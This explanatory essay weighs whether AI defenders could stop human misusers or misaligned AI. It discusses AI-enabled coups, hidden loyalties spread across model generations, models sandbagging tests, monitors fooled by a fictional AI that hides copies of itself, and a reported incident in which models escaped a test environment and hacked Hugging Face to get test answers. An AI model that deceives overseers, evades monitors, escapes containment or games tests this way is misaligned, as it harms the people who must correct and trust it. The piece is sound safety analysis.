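One reason equally capable defenders might not protect us is that attack is easier than defence. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, last revised in 2024, Byrnes writes that an ambitious and methodical person using existing technology might just be able to release a disease 100 times deadlier than Covid-19, or even 30 such diseases at once. The same person might be able to start a nuclear war by hacking early-warning systems or bribing their operators. He suspects that people are still alive largely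 because those most capable of such things have not been trying to kill everyone. If so, the world has been safe so far because few capable people had the motive, and equal capability has contributed little. This reason applies fully to human misusers, since Byrnes's examples are human.

Another argument is that people will not trust good AI enough to let it defend them. Its owners would slow it down by insisting on approving each step, and they may forbid the aggressive measures that would work. *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that a defensive AI would also effectively have to stay within the law, because the people and companies that control it are liable for what it does. This would apply even if breaking into a computer were the only way to stop an attack. Terrorist groups do not have this constraint. It is weaker for states, which can authorise their police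 and armed forces to do things that would be illegal for a company.

Byrnes also expects defenders to lack resources. This seems to be his weakest reason when the attackers are a small group of humans, because states and large companies start with far more computing power. But he points out that intelligent agents can turn a few resources into many, as Warren Buffett and Adolf Hitler did. An AI can also copy itself onto rented or hacked computers. A misuser could order an obedient AI to do the same, so a small initial share of the world's AI might not stay small. The defenders would need to notice the growth while they could still stop it.

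His remaining reason is that defenders would have to prevent bad AI from coming into existence, because fighting it afterwards may not work. The equivalent for human misusers is keeping dangerous models away from them, which is harder once a developer has published a model's weights or a thief has copied them.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He sees more hope in extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building artificial general intelligence, or building a huge defence system after an AI catastrophe. People could also defend themselves with friendly AI that is not corrigible, meaning it would not let them correct it or shut it down. He thinks societies are unlikely to adopt such measures. Non-corrigible AI would also fall outside the defender argument, which assumes that the defenders'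 AI obeys them.

Byrnes makes a related objection to the strategy-stealing assumption. He accepts the reasoning that follows from it but thinks the assumption itself is mostly false, because an unaligned AI could use wars, pandemics and food shortages against humans, or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, while humans could not harm it much in the same way. The AI might also lie and steal more freely, and would not have to reconcile the beliefs and goals of many people. Christiano listed most of these problems himself, so he and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether the assumption is still a good enough approximation.

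The objection is weaker against human misusers, since they need food and oxygen too. They might survive a plague by preparing a vaccine in secret, or a famine by hoarding grain, but these preparations take time and could give them away. People who do not mind dying do not need to prepare, which is why Bostrom's apocalyptic residual is so dangerous despite being small.

The possibility of a first strike is another problem for the strategy-stealing assumption. If two groups could each win by destroying the other without warning, they would have the same strategy available, as the assumption requires, but this would not protect the group that moved second. Defenders who control 99 per cent of the world's resources could perhaps eliminate an attacker with overwhelming force, but only if they knew the attacker existed.

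Byrnes gives two historical examples of a majority failing to use its strength. Joseph Stalin would have lost a fight against all other Russians combined, yet he gained totalitarian control of Russia. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán with a force outnumbered 5,000 to 1 by the native population, which he ended up dominating. Both relied on deception and treachery as well as force, and their opponents never fought as a single side. These cases are awkward for the defender argument because the winners were human and went on to rule. But neither man won because destruction was easy. Stalin rose within a party that already controlled the state, and Cortés found allies among the Aztecs' enemies, so the cases are better evidence that defenders may fail to unite, or may help the attacker, than that attack is easier than defence.

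### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Whether attack is cheaper than defence can also depend on how much both sides spend. A common way to measure the balance is the ratio of what an attacker must spend to win to what the defender spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this ratio can change a great deal as spending rises, even if both sides increase theirs equally. For example, if an attacker needs 3 million dollars to defeat 1 million dollars of defence, they may need more or less than 6 million to defeat 2 million, so a single ratio of 3 to 1 could be misleading.

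A wall that covers a whole border, for example, is much more than twice as useful as one that covers half of it, because an army can go round the shorter wall. In 1940 Germany took advantage of a gap in the Maginot Line, a string of French fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border. Cost appears to have been an important reason for the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

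They expect many conflicts to follow this pattern, in which higher spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. While spending is low, the attacker can use extra resources to exploit places the defender has left weak. They call this "gap exploitation". Since the number of places to attack is limited, a defender who keeps spending will eventually protect nearly all of them, which they call "defensive saturation".

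Their main example from computing concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. An attacker who spends *A* units finds *A* flaws. If the defender spends *D* units, the chance that the defender has missed any particular one of them is (*N* − *D*)/*N*. As long as neither side spends more than *N*, the attacker can therefore expect this many zero days:

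*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

The table applies the formula to a system with ten flaws.

| Effort by each side | Zero days the attacker can expect | Effort an attacker would need to expect one zero day against that defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | impossible |

The attacker does best when each side spends five units. At that point the defender can outspend the attacker by two and a half to one and still expect to miss one flaw that the attacker finds. At nine units, the attacker has to spend slightly more than the defender for the same result, a change that a fixed value of *r* would not show.

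The table also shows that needing only one gap helps the attacker until the defender has found every flaw. This is a serious problem for defenders through most of the range, and even at nine units each, the attacker can expect almost one zero day. Defenders may therefore face a long period in which better tools on both sides make them less safe or bring little relief.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, that flaws do not get harder to find, and that the two sides find them independently. They report that reasonable changes to their assumptions leave the basic mechanism intact. If the two sides instead tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits, because it can fix any flaw that both have found and fewer become zero days. This could be an unexpected benefit of equally capable AI, since attackers and defenders who use similar models may well find similar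 flaws.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in cyberdefence. If attackers invest and defenders do not, the attackers gain the advantage, even if the balance would favour defenders at higher spending.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. First, a defender can hold any point it fully covers. Second, with enough investment, it can cover every point. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker can get through somewhere. Fourth, success at a single point is enough to matter, so an attack fails as a whole only if it fails at every point.

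Missile defence probably does not meet all of these conditions. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets through hits. The ship can expect one hit if each side fires ten and 100 hits if each side fires 1,000, although the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. The ship could prevent this increase only by firing so many interceptors that no missile could get past them, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Adding weapons on both sides would therefore probably keep helping the attacker, however many each side already had.

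Their analysis therefore does not resolve Bostrom's worry. They left attacks with pathogens and various forms of terrorism for future work, and these are among the cases in which a small group might do the most damage. Bostrom's glass-and-metal bomb fails their first condition if no amount of government spending would let a city withstand the explosion. Policing might restore something like the pattern if enough surveillance could cover every place where someone might build a bomb, but states would need far closer coverage than they have now.

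### How AI may shift the balance in different fields

Because of these differences, AI could favour defenders in one field and attackers in another. In cybersecurity, Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automating the search for flaws would have an ambiguous effect in the short term. In the long run, they expected it to favour defence decisively if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that many people believe attackers already have the advantage, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that automated attacks could increase it. Much depends on whether organisations install the defences that AI makes possible, and the cyber record of 2026 can help to test this.

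Defenders seem to be worse off in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that work on defensive AI can help attackers, since a tool that finds software flaws is useful both to people who fix them and to people who exploit them. It treats how to shift the balance towards safety as a largely open question.

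Averaging *r* across fields would be misleading, because attackers can choose where to attack. Excellent cyberdefences give a government little protection against a group that has decided to make a biological virus. Defenders have to be strong enough in every field where one successful attack would be catastrophic, so the field with the highest *r* matters most.

### Destroying the world and ruling it

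An advantage for attackers makes it easier to destroy things, but someone who wants to rule also has to defend. A new dictator would have to guard data centres, power stations, supply lines and his own life against opponents who could use the same weapons. If anyone could make Bostrom's bomb, no regime could expect to keep its capital city for long. A human ruler would also need people to keep the economy running. Byrnes makes a similar point about AI: as long as it depends on people for electricity and chips, wiping them out would be "a murder-suicide" rather than a power grab. He thinks this is unlikely to happen by accident but could if a programmer wanted everyone dead. He also warns that the dependence may last only years, and that an AI seeking power might entrench itself before it ends. Offence-dominance is therefore a strong reason to fear that a small group of human misusers could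 cause mass death, but a much weaker reason to fear that they could gain a decisive advantage.

The main exception is an attack that leaves nobody able to strike back. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which one superpower could easily track the other's missile submarines, nuclear weapons were easier to destroy, and nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. Whoever struck first would have destroyed the other side and survived relatively unscathed, with far less left to defend against. AI might make such a strike possible by finding hidden weapons or disabling the systems that control them. But the attacker would need to disarm every serious opponent at nearly the same time and still have enough force left to govern the survivors, which is much more plausible for a powerful state than for a terrorist cell. A small group could instead seek power through blackmail, but its members would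 have to stay hidden or protected for as long as they wanted people to obey them.

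## The view that the most dangerous misusers already control the strongest AI

The defender argument depends on the misuser being an outsider who has to get past states and companies with AI at least as good as the misuser's. A head of government or the leaders of an AI company would be insiders who may already direct the strongest systems, in which case no equally capable defender exists. These are the powerful misusers in Shlegeris's classification.

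Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give a detailed version of this objection in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, far beyond anything available when they wrote. They concede that if everyone had such AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. This is very close to the defender argument. But they expect access to be unequal, and they warn that some of the defenders' AI may really be working for the attacker.

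They make no claim about how many people would try. A plotter might want glory, serve an ideology, or believe that disaster will follow if someone else is in charge. They think the most plausible plotter starts out seeking much less power, and that many plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity.

### Replacing the people a coup needs

Even dictators depend on soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policy, and any of them can refuse. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check if leaders replaced these people with systems "singularly loyal" to one person. The greatest danger would come from robots and drones that fully replace soldiers. A plotter would not need to automate the whole army, since coups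 have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening.

An army might buy such machines for ordinary reasons. The head of state is often its formal commander and can plausibly ask for systems that obey him. Military AI in 2025 followed instructions, and its human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. People may not want a machine to decide that an order is illegal. In a war or other emergency, governments might also deploy systems before testing them properly.

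AI in civilian offices could produce the same result more slowly. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. A leader could use a vast, obedient AI workforce to pursue opponents for every minor offence, or to replace the electoral commission officials who are supposed to check him. Once he was in control, strikes would achieve little, and he could replace even the supporters who had helped him.

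Equal capability does not protect the defenders here because their AI works for the attacker. Better systems would not help a general who opposed the coup if those systems were under the same command structure.

### Hidden loyalties

A system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are best placed to create one. A chief executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until one of them was running the army's drones. The army's checks at purchase might come too late, because the AI that designed the drones would already be compromised and could work hard to get them through the tests.

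Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues considered this deception basic and easy to discover. They also thought that inserting a hidden loyalty into a prominent model took so much technical work that coworkers would probably notice. They expect the automation of AI research to remove that obstacle. They are less sure that detection will fall behind, since methods for finding hidden loyalties will also improve. They worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its training data and its models' internals.

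A hidden loyalty can make capability parity appear to hold when it does not. In the earlier arithmetic, suppose a plotter openly controls 10 per cent of the world's AI and the defenders use the other 90. The plot succeeds only if stopping an attack takes more than nine times the resources of making one. Now suppose that two thirds of the defenders' AI is secretly loyal to the plotter. He then controls 70 per cent, and the plot succeeds if defence takes more than about 0.43 times the resources of attack, so he would win even if defence took only half as much. The defenders might be even worse off, because the disloyal systems could give them bad advice until the coup began.

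### Exclusive access to the best models

Attackers can also have better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect access to become concentrated in two ways. First, the number of leading developers may shrink because training becomes more expensive or because a government merges them into one national project. If AI can improve itself, the first developer to automate its research might also pull far ahead of the others. Second, fewer people within each developer may be able to use its best models. A company has good reason to restrict a model that can design weapons, and automation would leave fewer researchers who needed the model for their work. But the chief executive could demand an exemption. In the extreme case, one person would direct millions of AI systems.

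Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI greatly speeds up research, a head start of a few months could become an enormous lead. Outsiders might not know about that lead, since in April 2025 developers had no obligation to disclose what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests.

These advantages reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to an AI that is superb at strategy could ask it how to get loyal AI systems into the army. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways a plotter could then gain control of military force.

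| Route | What the plotter needs | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military AI that puts one person's orders first | Divide control among officers, or require several approvals |
| Hidden loyalty | Influence over the AI that designs or runs the weapons | Buy from several suppliers that use different developers' AI |
| Hacking | Much better hacking AI than anyone else has | Use strong AI to secure military systems before releasing it widely |
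| Secret build-up | AI that can design and manufacture weapons without human workers | Government oversight of weapons research and of factories that could switch to weapons |

Only the secret build-up can work if the army has not yet deployed AI weapons. It is also the hardest to imagine without AI, because building a private army has always taken so many people and so much time that somebody would have noticed.

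Seizing one country is still well short of a decisive advantage over the whole world. Davidson and colleagues argue that very rapid progress might make the leading AI country dominant over all others, so a coup there could in effect give the plotter control of the world. They name the United States as the leader in 2025 and China as a possible future one. If the new ruler controlled only one state, foreign powers could prevent him from making his regime permanent, though they might instead agree never to interfere. The objection is therefore stronger as a warning about national dictatorship than about global control, which would also require the plotter's country to have much stronger AI than any other.

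Totalitarian rule may not require a coup. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* describes a route to it in which control expands gradually in response to other dangers from AI. This process could start with the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom thinks might be needed to stop small groups. The Center on Long-Term Risk nevertheless considers war the most worrying kind of AI misuse, partly because wars have often made new technologies destructive.

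### Why better alignment may help the misuser

If would-be dictators need obedient AI, research that makes AI more obedient could help them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this is plausible for several techniques already in use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer, usually to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a poisoner as well as to a chemist. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but a small amount of further training can undo the harmlessness. Another technique, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly and can make the model more honest or less inclined to seek power, or do the reverse.

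"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a method in which a model replaces the human raters, acknowledges this problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote its warning that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Ordinary users can exploit such techniques only as far as a developer's access rules allow, but the developer's own staff can apply them at will, and a government could coerce them into doing so.

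Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think alignment always increases misuse. Besides an alignment target that includes everyone, they consider static alignment, which would make long plots harder but could soon turn into misalignment. Partial alignment might be enough to prevent an AI takeover without making the AI reliable enough for a dictator to depend on. Researchers might also make AI less likely to seek power by giving it limited goals, or habits instead of long-range planning, neither of which gives an operator finer control.

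A more ambitious exception is an AI that resists misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a superhuman system with this as a lasting goal would usually succeed. It would be hard to persuade anyone to build it, though, since customers want assistants that do what they ask. Many safety researchers also want AI to be corrigible, which means that people can correct it, but this would also let a dictator redirect it.

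They see more promise in robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone gives it unusual or hostile inputs. They also favour AI control, which covers methods for limiting harm from systems that nobody fully trusts, and above all good governance. Slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and clarifying who is liable for harm could reduce both misuse and misalignment. They add that social arrangements have more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover, because an AI powerful enough to take over would by assumption overcome those arrangements. This partly supports the defender argument, since institutions would have a better chance against human misusers, though they have to be independent of the person they are meant to restrain.

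Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still do not recommend giving up on alignment, which may be worth the added misuse risk. But someone who assigns misuse a small share of AI risk because they think alignment is hard should assign it a larger share if alignment turns out to be easy.

### When states are the misusers

Policies that protect against weak misusers can fail against powerful ones or even help them. Ngo uses bioweapons as an example in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. People usually worry that terrorists will use open-weight models to make them, which is a reason not to publish the models. But Ngo believes military programmes have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. A state with such a programme will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so restricting open models would do little to stop the state and could deprive its potential victims of a means of defence. Ngo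 says someone worried about states might therefore want more open models.

He suggests replacing the distinction between misuse and misalignment with the idea of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders often won't know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, and he thinks they usually don't need to know. Small coalitions are most dangerous when AI is widely available, and large ones when a few actors control it.

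Ngo also points out that finding a hidden trigger planted in a model is much like finding a model that is waiting for a chance to betray its developers. Methods designed to catch misaligned AI could therefore help uncover a hidden loyalty, if somebody uses them to look for one.

### Rival companies and states

One reply is that no president or chief executive controls all of the world's AI. Davidson and colleagues agree that the risk is much higher with a single leading developer. If several developers have similar capabilities, their systems can monitor one another in sensitive settings, and a hidden loyalty built into one company's AI will not affect every weapon the army buys. They therefore advise governments not to merge developers into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. A merger could reduce racing between developers and improve protection against theft.

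Rival companies are a good defence against a company slightly behind or ahead of them, but they cannot see most of what happens inside a competitor, and they have no armies. They are a weak defence against a head of state, who can regulate them, buy their products or take them over. Foreign states have armies and could resist a new dictator's attempt to rule beyond his borders. They are poorly placed to stop the coup that brought him to power, because it could be over within days and invading a nuclear-armed country to restore its constitution would be extremely dangerous.

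### Employees who refuse

As long as people build and run AI, a plotter has to recruit or deceive them. Engineers might notice an unexplained training run or an executive asking for a model without safeguards. They could then tell the public or refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues want companies to strengthen this check by having several people review all the code used to develop a model and by dividing the work among separate teams. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers.

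A company could restrict its most sensitive work to a few people for sound security reasons. If those people later used the secrecy to hide a plot, other employees would have no way of knowing and so could not report it. Employees would also lose their power to obstruct a plot as AI took over their jobs, so this defence is likely to be strongest while AI is still too weak for a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies keep giving employees influence over AI development even after AI could replace them.

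### Models trained to refuse

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, developers could train it to refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious soldier would. Davidson and colleagues propose writing such rules into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its models to behave. The models would follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty into an AI system. They could also alert independent parties when someone asked for help with a coup. A president attempting a coup would then face resistance from the AI systems he had hoped to use.

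These models would sometimes defy their operator, so they would not be aligned in the sense used so far. They would themselves act as defenders, so this reply assumes less obedience than the defender argument requires.

Refusal could stop an opportunist who asks for something plainly illegal. It is less reliable in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities each claim that the law is on their side. Developers could train AI to follow a committee's rulings, but then the committee could stage the coup. A plotter could also divide the work into tasks that look innocent, such as lobbying, which is legal, or searching for software flaws, which defenders also do. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to record how people use their models and review the records later, since a pattern may emerge only over many sessions.

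The greatest weakness of relying on a model to refuse is that someone who controls the model can retrain it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 resisted harmful requests even from its designers, but they consider this unstable because the designers could change it. In 2025, employees of AI companies also had access to versions with few safeguards. For refusal to be effective against a chief executive, a company would need security that the chief executive could not override.

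### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 AI companies began to let outside evaluators work alongside their staff, which could help expose a plot that employees missed. Testing a model only once it is finished may be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, for example if a misaligned model tries to corrupt its successor. A hidden loyalty could spread from one generation of models to the next in the same way.

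METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal systems, including the models' unedited reasoning. Such access makes it harder for a company to conceal a large lead, although evaluators can test only the models they know about. METR was assessing the risk from misaligned AI agents and was not looking for executives planning a coup.

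In September, the heads of several AI companies promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. More than 100 researchers and others then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators have full editorial control and no significant business with the companies they assess. Editorial control had been a problem in June, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

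Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that by mid-October a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access at the company and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems as the subjects of the assessments. Apollo's part involves six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

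These arrangements at OpenAI fell short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them and praised the choice of partners, but wrote that they did not provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than promised. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers can at least judge how far to rely on its findings.

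With enough access, evaluators could probably find some hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues say auditors need to examine a model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and its history of changes. The Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估* that OpenAI's assessors may consult internal models, source code and training data, which would cover much of this list. But Apollo is looking for models that subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. A model that openly and faithfully helped a chief executive plan a coup would not be doing that, and could pass.

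Giving evaluators a wider remit would help. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they also examine how a company monitors its internal AI agents and what permissions those agents have, which could reveal that one executive was able to run agents without any record. GovAI also recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Such a system would be more likely than a pilot of a few weeks to expose a plot that took years.

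Even then, evaluators could warn people about a plot more easily than they could stop it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that evaluators' work may achieve little if it has little influence on companies' decisions. A chief executive bent on taking power could end their access, though doing so suddenly would itself be a warning. Evaluators inside a company also cannot see how a president or an army uses its models elsewhere. Their warnings would still have to reach a court, legislature or board with enough power and independence to act.

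### Lower probability and greater harm

Even if these checks make human takeover less likely than AI takeover, human takeover could still account for more of the expected harm if its consequences would be worse. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking they would be, because current AI models seem kinder and more honest than most people, while people who seize power are more likely to be cruel or vengeful. He recognises that an AI takeover would mean alignment had at least partly failed, so the AI's values might be much worse than those of current models. A human ruler with secure power and abundant wealth might also have less reason to mistreat people.

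Suppose, for illustration, that AI takeover has a probability of 10 per cent and human takeover 6 per cent. Human takeover would contribute more expected harm if it were more than about 1.7 times as bad as AI takeover. A risk allocation based only on probability would still put AI takeover well ahead.

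## The view that misaligned AI would face aligned defenders too

A critic can accept the defender argument's claims about human misusers and still think that misaligned AI would face aligned defenders too. If one developer's AI is misaligned while other developers' systems still obey their operators, those systems could fight it just as they would fight a terrorist's AI. Misalignment would then deserve less extra weight, relative to misuse, than many people give it.

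### LeCun's narrow AI

The AI scientist Yann LeCun gave an early version of this view in a Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun thought that only a long series of stupid engineering mistakes could produce a general AI that wanted to take over the world. If somebody built one anyway, others could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. He noted that a 30-dollar toy can already beat its owner at chess, and argued that, given the same computing resources, the narrow AI would win because it could devote everything to this task while its opponent also had to work on taking over the world.

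LeCun marked the post as not really serious, so Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ignored the proposal and replied only to LeCun's remarks about the risk. He wrote that people who worried about AI agreed the danger was probably decades away, and that they feared incidental harm from an AI pursuing some other goal, not malevolence. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that a system told to optimise some things will often push everything else to extremes. That warning also applies to LeCun's narrow AI, since nothing in the goal of destroying another AI would keep it from damaging the hospital computers on which its target is running.

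Chess is also a poor guide to this kind of fight because a hostile AI could copy itself onto computers around the world. A defending AI that could find every copy, see through the hostile AI's deceptions and persuade the computers' owners to cooperate would not be narrow. In a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer considered using "hunter/killer" AI against a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide. He found it more targeted than disrupting the internet, but speculative, uncertain to work against a sophisticated opponent, and liable to escape control itself.

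### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which developers soon build superhuman AI. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the economy. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered diseases, then triggers them with a chemical spray.

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet people in the same scenario cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

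He estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, prompt warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and even crude improvements to the immune system by a factor of one and a half. Together, these would reduce transmission about eighteenfold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He doesn't expect a clean victory for humans, but an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably fail in part.

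Buterin is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. An attacker with exclusive access to a superintelligent bug-finder would do great damage at first, but if everyone had such tools, developers could find the flaws in critical software before releasing it. To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have loyal AI on their own devices that is only slightly less capable than the AI trying to manipulate them.

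He names three preconditions for this. The leading AI must not control every local police force and other security body, must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. These conditions assume much of what is in dispute, because security bodies that run on misaligned AI would not be independent of the attacker in any useful sense.

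Rivals also have to keep up with the leader. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth itself speeds up, a small lead widens. For example, a developer six months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but less than 2 per cent if it doubles every month.

Kokotajlo reposted the essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. In the comments, he agreed that a friendly AI of similar power could foil any particular plan of attack, but feared that one six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, thought such a delay would matter little, because building the physical infrastructure for either a defence or a takeover would take years. Kokotajlo also argued that surviving the first strike would not be enough, since a France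 with an unhackable power grid would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

The two men disagree less about policy. Buterin thinks defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead, so he opposes building a single dominant AI and hoping it is aligned. Kokotajlo shares that worry. Both favour more time, and in July 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

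### The balance, threat by threat

*AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post by two writers, examines how AI that obeys its operators would fare against hostile AI in six fields. Its ratings, which the writers call speculative, apply to both misaligned AI and human misusers.

| Field | Balance in 2025 | What AI could add to attack | What AI could add to defence |
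|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Rapid design of new pathogens | Faster detection, vaccines that spread by themselves |
| Cybersecurity | Moderately favours attack | Finding and exploiting flaws, self-copying | Automatic patching, mathematical proofs that code is secure |
| Mass propaganda | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Disinformation in huge volumes | Verification and tools against manipulation |
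| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to a person's weaknesses | Personal AI advisers that detect manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on the case | Better drones, new weapons | Surveillance, fast response, hardened infrastructure |
| Economic competition | Uncertain | Earning or stealing resources | Occupying markets before hostile AI does |

None of the six clearly favours defence. Aligned AI defenders would therefore not guarantee the defeat of either a misaligned AI or a terrorist.

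The post also considers whose consent a defensive AI needs before it may act. On this point, a misaligned AI could be easier to defend against than a human misuser. A company that realises its AI has stopped obeying will normally want help shutting it down, so the defenders will have legal permission to act. A human misuser who owns the AI will refuse, and the defenders may then need the police, who can act only after someone has broken the law and only within their own territory. But the owner of a misaligned AI can help only after discovering the problem.

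Some defences would work without anyone knowing the attacker's intentions. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a later post by one of the same writers, points out that stopping AI at the moment it tries to do harm would protect against misaligned systems, rogue states and power-hungry companies at once. The writer doubts that this is feasible, because the world is full of weapons, reactors and water supplies that an attacker could turn against people. Disconnecting computers from the internet did not keep out Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. The people securing these targets would also have to trust any AI that helped them.

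### Which systems can the defenders trust?

The multipolar post ends with a fictional example in which defence succeeds. LogiCore-7, a logistics AI, passes all its alignment tests even though its goal is to expand its own control. Once deployed, it hides copies of itself in other systems and describes them as protection against faults. Separate monitoring systems detect unusual encrypted traffic and heavy use of computing power, and human operators disconnect it in time.

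The story depends on the monitors being honest. If LogiCore-7's developer had built the monitors from the same model, they might have reported that nothing was wrong. The operators would have had no obvious way to tell, since LogiCore-7 itself had passed the best available tests. An aligned AI is of limited use to defenders who can't distinguish it from a misaligned one, which is why Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in the LessWrong discussion that people's ability to evaluate alignment may matter more than their ability to produce it.

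A real incident in July 2026 was much easier to handle. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face shut them out two days later. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the security team first tried a leading American model, whose safeguards blocked the work, and then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

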